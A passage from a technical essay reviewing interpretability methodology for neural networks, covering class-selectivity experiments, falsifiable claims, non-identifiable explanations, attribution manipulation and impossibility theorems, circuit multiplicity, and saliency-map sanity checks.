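Researchers had run experiments much like the one in the third version, and the results conflicted. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews studies of class selectivity, a neuron's tendency to respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats. Morcos and other colleagues had ablated single neurons and found that networks with more class-selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes worse. Amjad and colleagues confirmed this for single neurons, but when they ablated many together, selectivity seemed to help. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating class-selective neurons lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class the neuron responded to most. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

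Ablation was a poor way to test whether a network needs selective neurons. If several neurons perform the same function, removing one will have little effect even when that function is essential. Ablation also damages a network that was trained with the neuron in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selectivity.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They scored each neuron with an index, given here without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

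$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Training normally minimises a measure of the network's mistakes. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the network's average selectivity from this measure, so a negative $\alpha$ penalised selectivity and a positive one rewarded it.

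One study penalised class selectivity in neural networks and set out what each outcome would mean. Accuracy should fall if networks need selectivity, rise if it hurts them, and stay the same if it is irrelevant. In ResNet18, an image classifier, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity was down to 0.12, and fell further once selectivity dropped below about 0.10. A second network lost only about 2% of its accuracy when selectivity was cut by a factor of 20. The researchers had expected extra selectivity to help or make no difference, but even the smallest reward for it lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest cut it to about 25%.

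The networks' selectivity might only have moved from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations, and found that selectivity had fallen there too, except in the last two convolutional layers. It hardly changed in those layers, so some of it may have moved to combinations there.

These results refute the claim that image classifiers need to learn much class selectivity in single neurons. They don't show whether an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, uses the selectivity it has, because a network trained with the penalty may classify images differently.

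### Defining the task

To keep the test and the claim from drifting apart, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that analysts specify three things:

- $\mu$, the questions that the explanation has to answer, and how much weight each one gets. A question might be what the network outputs for a given sentence, or what it would output if one activation had a different value.
- $\mathcal{E}$, the set of explanations allowed, such as all linear probes on one layer.
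- $D$, the measure of how far an explanation's answer is from the true one.

The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

$\mathfrak{C}$ stands for the network together with the kind of input under study. For a question $q$, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer and $S_e(q)$ is the answer obtained from the explanation. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions drawn from $\mu$. The analyst uses the explanation to answer many questions, measures how wrong each answer is, and averages the errors.

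For example, a probe might predict from one layer's activations whether a film review is positive. Each question asks for the label of one review, given its activations. The allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and $D$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If the probe mislabels 150 of 1,000 new reviews, its estimated error is 0.15. An analyst who had predicted an error below 0.10 would have to report that the prediction failed.

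For the GPT-2 circuit that completes "John gave a drink to", the allowed explanations are subsets of the network's parts. The questions ask which probabilities the full network gives to possible next words, over many sentences of this type. The circuit's answer comes from running the network with everything outside the circuit ablated. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree:

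$$D = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

$P(w)$ is the full network's probability for word $w$ and $Q(w)$ is the circuit's. Suppose the network gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%, while the circuit gives them 60% and 40%. Then $D = 0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4)$, or about 0.09.

The choice of $D$ can decide whether a circuit passes. For example, a circuit that preserves the preference for "Mary" over "John" but gives most of the probability to "the" would score well on Wang and colleagues' measure and badly on the divergence.

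If even the best explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has a large error, the problem is the kind of explanation, and the analyst should stop looking for a better linear probe or subset of heads. *The Dead Salmons* concedes that an analyst can still choose the three parts so that a favoured explanation comes out best, and asks only that the analyst report the choice. Readers can then see, for example, that $\mathcal{E}$ was a short list of candidates. This helps readers, but only making the choice before seeing the results prevents the analyst from fitting the choice to the results.

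### Four kinds of claim

*The Dead Salmons* also asks analysts to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The same probe can appear in all four kinds of claim, as the table shows for the probe that reads a program's length from a model that looks for security flaws.

| Kind | Example | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | On these 1,000 programs, a linear probe on layer 6 predicts length to within ten lines | The probe's errors are larger |
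| Predictive | The same probe works on programs in a language it was not trained on | The errors grow beyond a stated limit |
| Causal | Changing the activations that the probe reads changes how often the model reports a flaw | The reports stay the same |
| Mechanistic | Layer 6 computes length, and layer 9 uses it to decide whether to report a flaw | The reports change just as much when layer 9 receives the original length |

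Evidence for one row doesn't establish the rows below it, though people often write as if it did. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten well-known papers and judged that eight of them made causal claims in their abstracts only by implication. They ask authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, to list its assumptions. Authors who would rather not do this can describe what they found without claiming a cause. This is fair, provided that the title and conclusion also keep to descriptive wording.

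### Claims that someone will act on

Causal claims matter most when someone plans to repair a model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* requires a falsifiable debugging claim to have a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure.

Suppose a translation model turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor" when the sentence gives no hint of gender, and an analyst blames a neuron that links doctors with men. The claim "This neuron encodes gender bias" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that switching the neuron off will bring masculine translations below 60% in 500 new sentences of this kind, and will not change translations of sentences that say the doctor is a man. If those translations change too, the neuron may simply mark that someone is male, and the model needs that information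 to translate correctly.

According to *Rigorous Interpretation*, current causal methods often fall short in three ways. Intervening on a feature may change several behaviours at once. The same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose among them. In one case, researchers used chat transcripts to identify a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

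The paper treats all of these as failures of falsifiability, which seems wrong for the first two. If an analyst predicts that an intervention will work on every input and it works on only half, the claim was falsifiable and is now false. If nobody made that prediction, each failure looks like a quirk of the method. Competing features are a harder problem, because the claim about each one may pass its test.

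The paper also rates types of methods for falsifiability, giving probes and sparse autoencoders a "maybe" and attention heatmaps a "no". These ratings are a rough guide at best, because falsifiability depends on the claim, and an analyst can use the same probe to support a vague claim or a precise one.

### Blaming something else

A precise claim can still escape refutation. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but in his words "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When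 Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and discovered Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind experiments that replace activations: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the replacement doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the measure captures the behaviour in question. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls less than predicted, the analyst can keep the circuit and give up any of these assumptions instead. None of the ten papers fully tested such assumptions, although three did so in part. One person judged the papers, which were not a random sample. The standard is also stricter than asking whether the papers tested their circuits, as Wang and colleagues tested theirs.

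In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper says scientists may add an assumption to save a theory only if it makes the theory easier to refute, and they must then test the result as a new theory. Suppose an analyst predicts that disabling certain attention heads will greatly reduce a model's preference for one answer, but the preference barely falls. The analyst may propose that backup heads took over, because this predicts a large fall when the analyst disables the backups too. Saying that the measure must have missed the effect breaks the rule unless the analyst also names a better measure and predicts the result.

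A claim is easier to refute when people agree before the test on what would count against it. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", and doubted that psychoanalysts had ever discussed such criteria. For a claim about a circuit, the analyst would write down the replacement value, the test sentences, the measure and the smallest drop that counts as a success. The analyst would also list the faults that void the test, such as a bug in the code. A smaller drop would then count against the claim unless one of those faults caused it.

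*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example of a claim that could turn out false. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still draws on the expert's hint, and fixed the methods, controls and decision rules before looking at the test data. If a method failed on the test data, no other method could replace it.

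In one test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that encodes the hint, then altered the activations along it. In one model this had a large effect on the explanation, clearly larger than altering them along a random direction with matching geometry. An analyst free to choose the comparison could have reported only this one, but Eftekharizadeh had also required a comparison with a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carry no information about the hint. Altering the activations along that direction produced 61 to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed. A fourth model passed on one measure. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with two other possible explanations for it and did not change the criterion.

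Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that the hint's influence is "not established", since it could travel by a route that nobody tested. This is reasonable, but whether tests can refute a claim depends on how it is worded. No number of failed tests would refute the claim that the hint affects the explanation somehow, but an afternoon of testing could refute the more specific claim that altering this direction in this layer shifts the explanation more than altering the scrambled direction does.

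Fixing the terms in advance doesn't solve Duhem's problem. An analyst will sometimes have to report a failure when the claim was true and an assumption was wrong. The analyst can still believe the claim and test a revised version on new data, but can't publish the revised version as if it had been the original prediction.

### Exploratory work

Researchers who had to state a refutable claim before looking at anything would have few claims worth testing. *The Dead Salmons* therefore exempts exploratory work from this requirement, since its purpose is to produce hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos also call intuition essential and accept that a picture of what excites a neuron can suggest a hypothesis to test by another method. Popper compared Freud's account of the mind to Homer's stories about Olympus, but he thought Freud's account might contain important truths. He pointed out that nearly all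 scientific theories grew out of myths, and objected only when people claimed that observations supported a theory they had never tried to refute.

An analyst who uses this exemption should therefore call the work exploratory, keep its claims descriptive, and present any suggested cause as an untested hypothesis. The hypothesis should then be tested on new inputs, because the inputs that suggested it will tend to fit it. Eftekharizadeh used one part of the questions to try out methods, another to settle the remaining choices and a third for the test, and also reported the two abandoned methods.

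## Checking whether the evidence can single out one explanation

A claim can pass a test that an incompatible claim would also have passed. Suppose a network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are the readings of two thermometers in the same room, and the thermometers agree in every example anyone has recorded. Here are three functions that the network might compute:

| Function | Gradient | Output when both read 20 | Output when $x_1$ reads 20 and $x_2$ reads 0 |
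|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 20 | 20 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 20 | 0 |
| $5x_1 - 4x_2$ | (5, −4) | 20 | 100 |

All three give identical outputs on the recorded data, but an analyst who explained them by their gradients would give three incompatible accounts: only $x_1$ matters, only $x_2$ matters, or both matter and a warmer reading of $x_2$ lowers the output. The analyst can't tell which account is right from the network's behaviour on the data.

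A question is identifiable if the available evidence can single out one answer. The question "Which thermometer does the network rely on?" is not identifiable from the recorded data alone, but it becomes identifiable if someone runs the network on inputs where the thermometers give different readings, as in the last column. Someone with access to the parameters can also compute the gradient directly, and the result will be correct for that network. But the data did not favour that gradient over the others, so a retrained copy of the network might have a different one.

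In each of the three gradients the two numbers add up to 1, because warming the room by one degree raises the output by one degree. The data fix this sum but not how it is split between the thermometers. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) applies the same reasoning to images. A photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and real photographs occupy only a thin surface in that space. By a theorem of differential geometry, a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any derivatives at right angles to the surface. So a classifier's behaviour on real photographs fixes its gradient only along the surface, and someone who retrains the classifier can change the rest of the gradient to produce a chosen map.

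Rankings of features have the same problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of features in order. If one of two equally good models relies more on $x_1$ and the other more on $x_2$, a ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied, as it should for the thermometers.

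### Changing the attribution without changing the output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and changed the image. They took a photograph of a dog and the attribution map of a cat, then adjusted the dog's pixels step by step to minimise

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $x'$ is the altered one, $h$ gives the attribution map, $h^t$ is the cat's map, $g$ gives the network's outputs, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on keeping the outputs the same. After a few thousand steps, the photograph looked almost unchanged, the outputs had typically changed by about a thousandth, and the map resembled the cat's. This worked for six attribution methods, with 100 images each. In one case, the researchers made the map display a sentence saying it had been manipulated.

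They explain why this is possible by considering all the images that get the same score for "dog". These images form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it at every point. Moving along the surface doesn't change the score. If the surface is flat, the gradient's direction doesn't change either, but if the surface bends sharply, a tiny step can turn the gradient a long way. For example, moving 0.01 along the edge of a circle with a radius of 0.01 turns the perpendicular by about 57 degrees.

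Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the map can change between two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface:

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's parameters. The parameter $\beta$ comes from replacing the network's ReLU function with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$. ReLU, which many networks use, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph has a corner at zero, which creates creases in the surface where the curvature is infinite. Softplus rounds off the corner, and a smaller $\beta$ makes it rounder.

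The remedy is therefore to compute the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with $\beta$ around 1. This recovered the original maps from the manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but that map is considerably harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, gave similar protection but required more computation.

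Smoothing makes the map more stable, which is useful to anyone worried about tampering. It doesn't reveal which map was right, because the smoothed network is a slightly different function from the original. Each of the dog's two gradient maps was the correct gradient at its own image, but it would be a mistake to read either as the reason the network recognised a dog.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

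People often use an attribution to answer a question it was not designed for, such as whether a higher income would have helped an applicant. Suppose two lenders use models based only on income. Both models give a woman who earns £30,000 a 50% chance of approval, and both give an average chance of 40% across all applicants. Because income is the only feature, SHAP must attribute the whole difference of +10 percentage points to it in both models. But around £30,000, the chance of approval rises with income in one model and falls in the other, so she would need opposite advice for the two lenders even though her SHAP values are equal.

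Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the reference data.
- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

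The most common version of SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients. (Lundberg and Lee's version isn't linear when features are related, but it would still fail the lenders' applicants, because with one feature the two versions agree.)

The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood. The model class must also be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear functions elsewhere, as reasonably large ReLU networks can. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model in the class has both. One can find it by keeping the model fixed near the applicant and changing it elsewhere until it produces the desired score.

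Now suppose an analyst has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the approval rate falls or rises with income. Let the rule's sensitivity be the lowest probability with which it detects a fall, across all models in which there is one. Let its specificity be the lowest probability with which it correctly reports a rise, across all models in which there is one. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

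Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "rises" scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so both strategies reach this limit without using the attribution. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by "no better than random guessing". The result concerns the worst case, so SHAP isn't guaranteed to beat guessing, but it could still give the right answer for most of the networks people train.

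Their other results suggest that it often doesn't. For simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, they showed that the attribution can have the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the image datasets, where each feature was a single pixel, no method clearly beat guessing.

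A score of zero is just as easy to misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a criterion that is either in force or not, because such a feature can't vary continuously, but the inference is still unsafe. If one of two criteria raises the benefit by 5 points when added first and lowers it by 5 when added second, its Shapley value is zero.

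The theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. For sufficiently small changes to one feature, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, an analyst can run the model on many altered inputs and look at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that hold a watermark, in a model whose output can't change faster than its input. If changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this with a probability above 90%, with no risk of a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits narrow questions. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) interprets the theorem as support for methods built for a particular task over general-purpose ones like SHAP, which seems right.

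### Underspecification and overdetermination

An explanation can fail to be unique for two reasons, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a different remedy for each.

Underspecification means that several explanations fit the observed behaviour equally well, as with the thermometers. It mainly affects attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders. The recommended remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting the size of a probe, but this can leave a single explanation that is still wrong. The shortest gradient that fits the thermometer data, for example, is (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for all three functions. An analyst who can run the network on inputs where the thermometers disagree should do so before restricting the explanations.

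Overdetermination means that several internal pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It mainly affects circuits and other explanations based on interventions, and the remedy is to run more tests on the network.

*The Dead Salmons* works through a minimal example. A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$. The output $Y$ is 1 if $A$ or $B$ is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$. The four candidate circuits are neither part, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both. To test a circuit, the analyst sets every part outside it to 0 and compares the circuit's output with the full network's.

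Without further intervention, three of the four circuits make no errors, because $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together all output $X$. Choosing the smallest circuit that works still leaves two candidates, $A$ alone and $B$ alone. No general preference can decide between them, because swapping their names leaves the network unchanged.

As with redundant neurons, setting either part to 0 on its own leaves the network's output unchanged, so an analyst who looked only for a drop in performance might conclude that neither part matters.

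Suppose instead that the analyst asks five questions: what the output is with no intervention, with $A$ set to 0, with $A$ set to 1, with $B$ set to 0, and with $B$ set to 1. An intervention on a part outside the circuit doesn't affect the circuit's answer. If $X$ is 1 half the time, each circuit gives the wrong output with these frequencies:

| Circuit | No intervention | $A = 0$ | $A = 1$ | $B = 0$ | $B = 1$ | Average |
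|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| $A$ alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $B$ alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, when $B$ is set to 1, the network always outputs 1. The circuit with $A$ alone still outputs $X$, so it is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. Only the circuit with both parts gives the correct output for every question. Weighting the questions differently would change the averages, but that circuit would still score highest as long as each question had some weight.

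Adding questions can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but never enlarge it. In a large network, it is hard to know which questions to add. For example, an analyst studying GPT-2's circuit for completing "John gave a drink to" would have a reason to ask about the backup heads only after disabling the usual ones.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how bad the problem is by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. For example, the network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 without the second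 or the second without the first. The researchers wanted to know which way the network was using.

They first searched every possible subset of the network for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, and found an average of 536. That makes about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

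One neuron can have several labels. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count everything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only what is above 1.5. The best description is that the neuron adds, but the search allowed only logic gates. Some of the 45,500 explanations may therefore reflect a poor choice of vocabulary, and many of the 85 circuits probably overlap. Even so, an analyst who finds one of these explanations is not justified in publishing it as the way the network works.

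Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested for a match using interchange interventions, which set an internal value to what it would have been on a different input. If the network implements the algorithm, changing a value in the network should have the same effect on the output as changing the matching value in the algorithm. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

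Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These counts are too low because the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

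This last result offers some hope for large language models, which have to do many things at once. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toy models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they gave those layers only three neurons each to make them searchable.

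The problem has also come up in ordinary research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, who studied the same model on the same algorithmic task. Each team published an apparently valid explanation, but the two mechanisms are inconsistent with each other.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A language model is unlikely to store each of an algorithm's variables in its own neuron, so searching for the algorithm requires a mapping. The mapping converts the model's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold a given variable. The analyst swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts everything back, and runs the rest of the model. Analysts usually train the mapping so that as many swaps as possible produce the output the algorithm predicts. They report the success rate on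 test examples as the interchange intervention accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
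- in every layer, some activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network performs the task correctly.

If every sentence leaves a distinct trace in the activations, a powerful mapping can identify the sentence, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that produce that answer. The mapping then does the computing, using the network only as a record of the input.

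Their experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that can't do the task. They used the Pythia language models and the task of completing sentences like "John gave a drink to". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With an eight-layer neural network as the mapping, they reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including the start, when the model's parameters were still random.

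Linear mappings, which can only recombine the activations by weighted sums, had low accuracy for random models, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. So a linear mapping can help distinguish a model that has learned something from one that hasn't, while a sufficiently flexible one can't. But a linear mapping may miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly. This is the dilemma in the title, and Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to decide how complicated the mapping should be.

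The dilemma is less severe for two reasons. First, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks do. Second, Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping failed when they tested it on sentences with names it had not seen in training, so it had probably memorised the familiar names.

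Restricting the mapping to linear ones doesn't completely solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "the man is" and "the woman is". They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. A separate direction in the model's activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping can combine the neuron and this direction into a single coordinate. Copying that coordinate's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then pushes the verb towards "are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural.

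The researchers call this a parasite feature, and they found examples in pretrained models on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a faithful explanation has to pass the interchange test, but that passing isn't enough to show an explanation is faithful.

### Would simplicity settle it?

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they choose between them on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers should do the same with explanations of networks. They list explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and give most weight to three when choosing between rivals. An explanation should be simple, hard to vary, and fruitful (it predicts data nobody had seen when it was proposed).

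Simplicity is hard to apply as a criterion because it can be measured in several ways. Suppose one explanation involves a single attention head whose behaviour takes a page to describe, and another involves five heads that take a line each. The first has fewer parts but a longer description, so which one is simpler depends on the measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that such measures can disagree.

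In the two-pathway network, choosing the simplest circuit gives the wrong answer. All three working circuits fit the network's ordinary behaviour, but a preference for small circuits rejects the one that includes both parts, which is the only one that still fits after the further questions. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more neuron.

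An explanation is hard to vary if changing any detail makes it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with a score,

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the complexity of explanation $E$. An explanation counts as hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. This is a good way to catch explanations that someone has patched to fit awkward results. It doesn't separate $A$ from $B$, because exchanging one for the other leaves the score the same.

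Fruitfulness is more useful here because it requires new evidence. Setting $B$ to 1 produces a new observation, which the circuit with $A$ alone predicts badly. Simplicity is still a reasonable guide to which explanation to test first.

### Is there one true algorithm?

A realist about explanations would reply that the network implements one particular algorithm, even if many others appear to fit. The two-pathway network supports this view, since it really has two pathways and an analyst who asks enough questions will find both. But *The Dead Salmons* points out that a realist needs identifiable questions more than anyone, because a true algorithm is no use to an analyst whose evidence can't distinguish it from the false ones.

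The realist also has to decide which mappings count as implementing an algorithm. It would be absurd to say that a random network completes sentences about John and Mary just because a second network can be trained to make it look that way. Excluding such cases requires a restriction on mappings, and researchers disagree about which one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear mappings too permissive, while others consider them unnecessarily restrictive.

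A pragmatist would say that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it is useful. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, so nobody needs to choose between them. Similarly, Oh argues that an approximate explanation can advance science if researchers acknowledge its limits and test it properly.

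This is a good reply when the rival explanations agree on everything that someone will use them for, but often they don't. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the two-pathway network from passing on its input, and an analyst has told her that the circuit is $A$. This explanation predicts the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly, but when she switches off $A$, the network still passes on its input. The physicists' two sets of equations would never cause this problem, because they also agree about interventions.

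### Reporting the whole set

*The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. For the two-pathway network without interventions, the analyst would report that either pathway is sufficient and the data are consistent with both. For the thermometers, the analyst would report that the two effects add up to 1 and that the data don't determine the size of each. Both statements are true, and both can be refuted. For example, a network whose output rose by two degrees when the room warmed by one would contradict the statement about the thermometers.

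Having to report every explanation that fits also reduces the incentive for X-hacking. A lender, for example, couldn't present the most convenient explanation as the only one.

Listing 45,500 explanations in a report is impractical, and finding every explanation in a large network is impossible. But an analyst can report which parts appear in every explanation found, where the explanations differ, and which experiment would distinguish them. If every working circuit found includes a certain attention head, the claim that the head matters is much safer than any claim about the complete circuit. This depends on how thoroughly the analyst searched, because an undiscovered circuit might work without the head. An analyst who reports only one explanation should say whether and how they looked for another.

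## Running the method where the right answer is known

Nobody can look up the right explanation of a trained network, but an analyst can test a method on a network where the answer is known. If the network has learned nothing, a method that still returns a convincing explanation is at fault. If a known mechanism has been built into the network or dataset, the method should find it.

### Finding a story where there is none

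In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, the standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested thousands of small cubes of the scanned brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to seem predictive by chance.

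Such a correction would have removed the false evidence of emotion in the salmon, but it doesn't remove every false explanation of a neural network, because a method can detect a strong, repeatable pattern that has nothing to do with what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution maps for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned parameters of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the maps as they went. By the end the network could no longer recognise anything, so a map of what it had learned should have changed completely. The plain gradient map did change, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout. Its maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple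 algorithm that marks where brightness changes sharply, without using a network.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random, and argue that if the explanation stays the same, it never explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

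Whether a method passed sometimes depended on how one compared the maps. Integrated Gradients in effect multiplies gradients by the image, so the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. Someone who judged by eye, or who ignored the signs, would have thought the explanation had barely changed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradient unmodified during backpropagation produce different maps when the parameters are randomized.

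### Objections to the randomisation test

Other researchers used the randomisation test to choose between methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that it is unsuitable for this. When they covered parts of images with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the test, predicted the effect on the network's output much better than the gradient did.

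Part of their explanation is that the test rewards noise. A common way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

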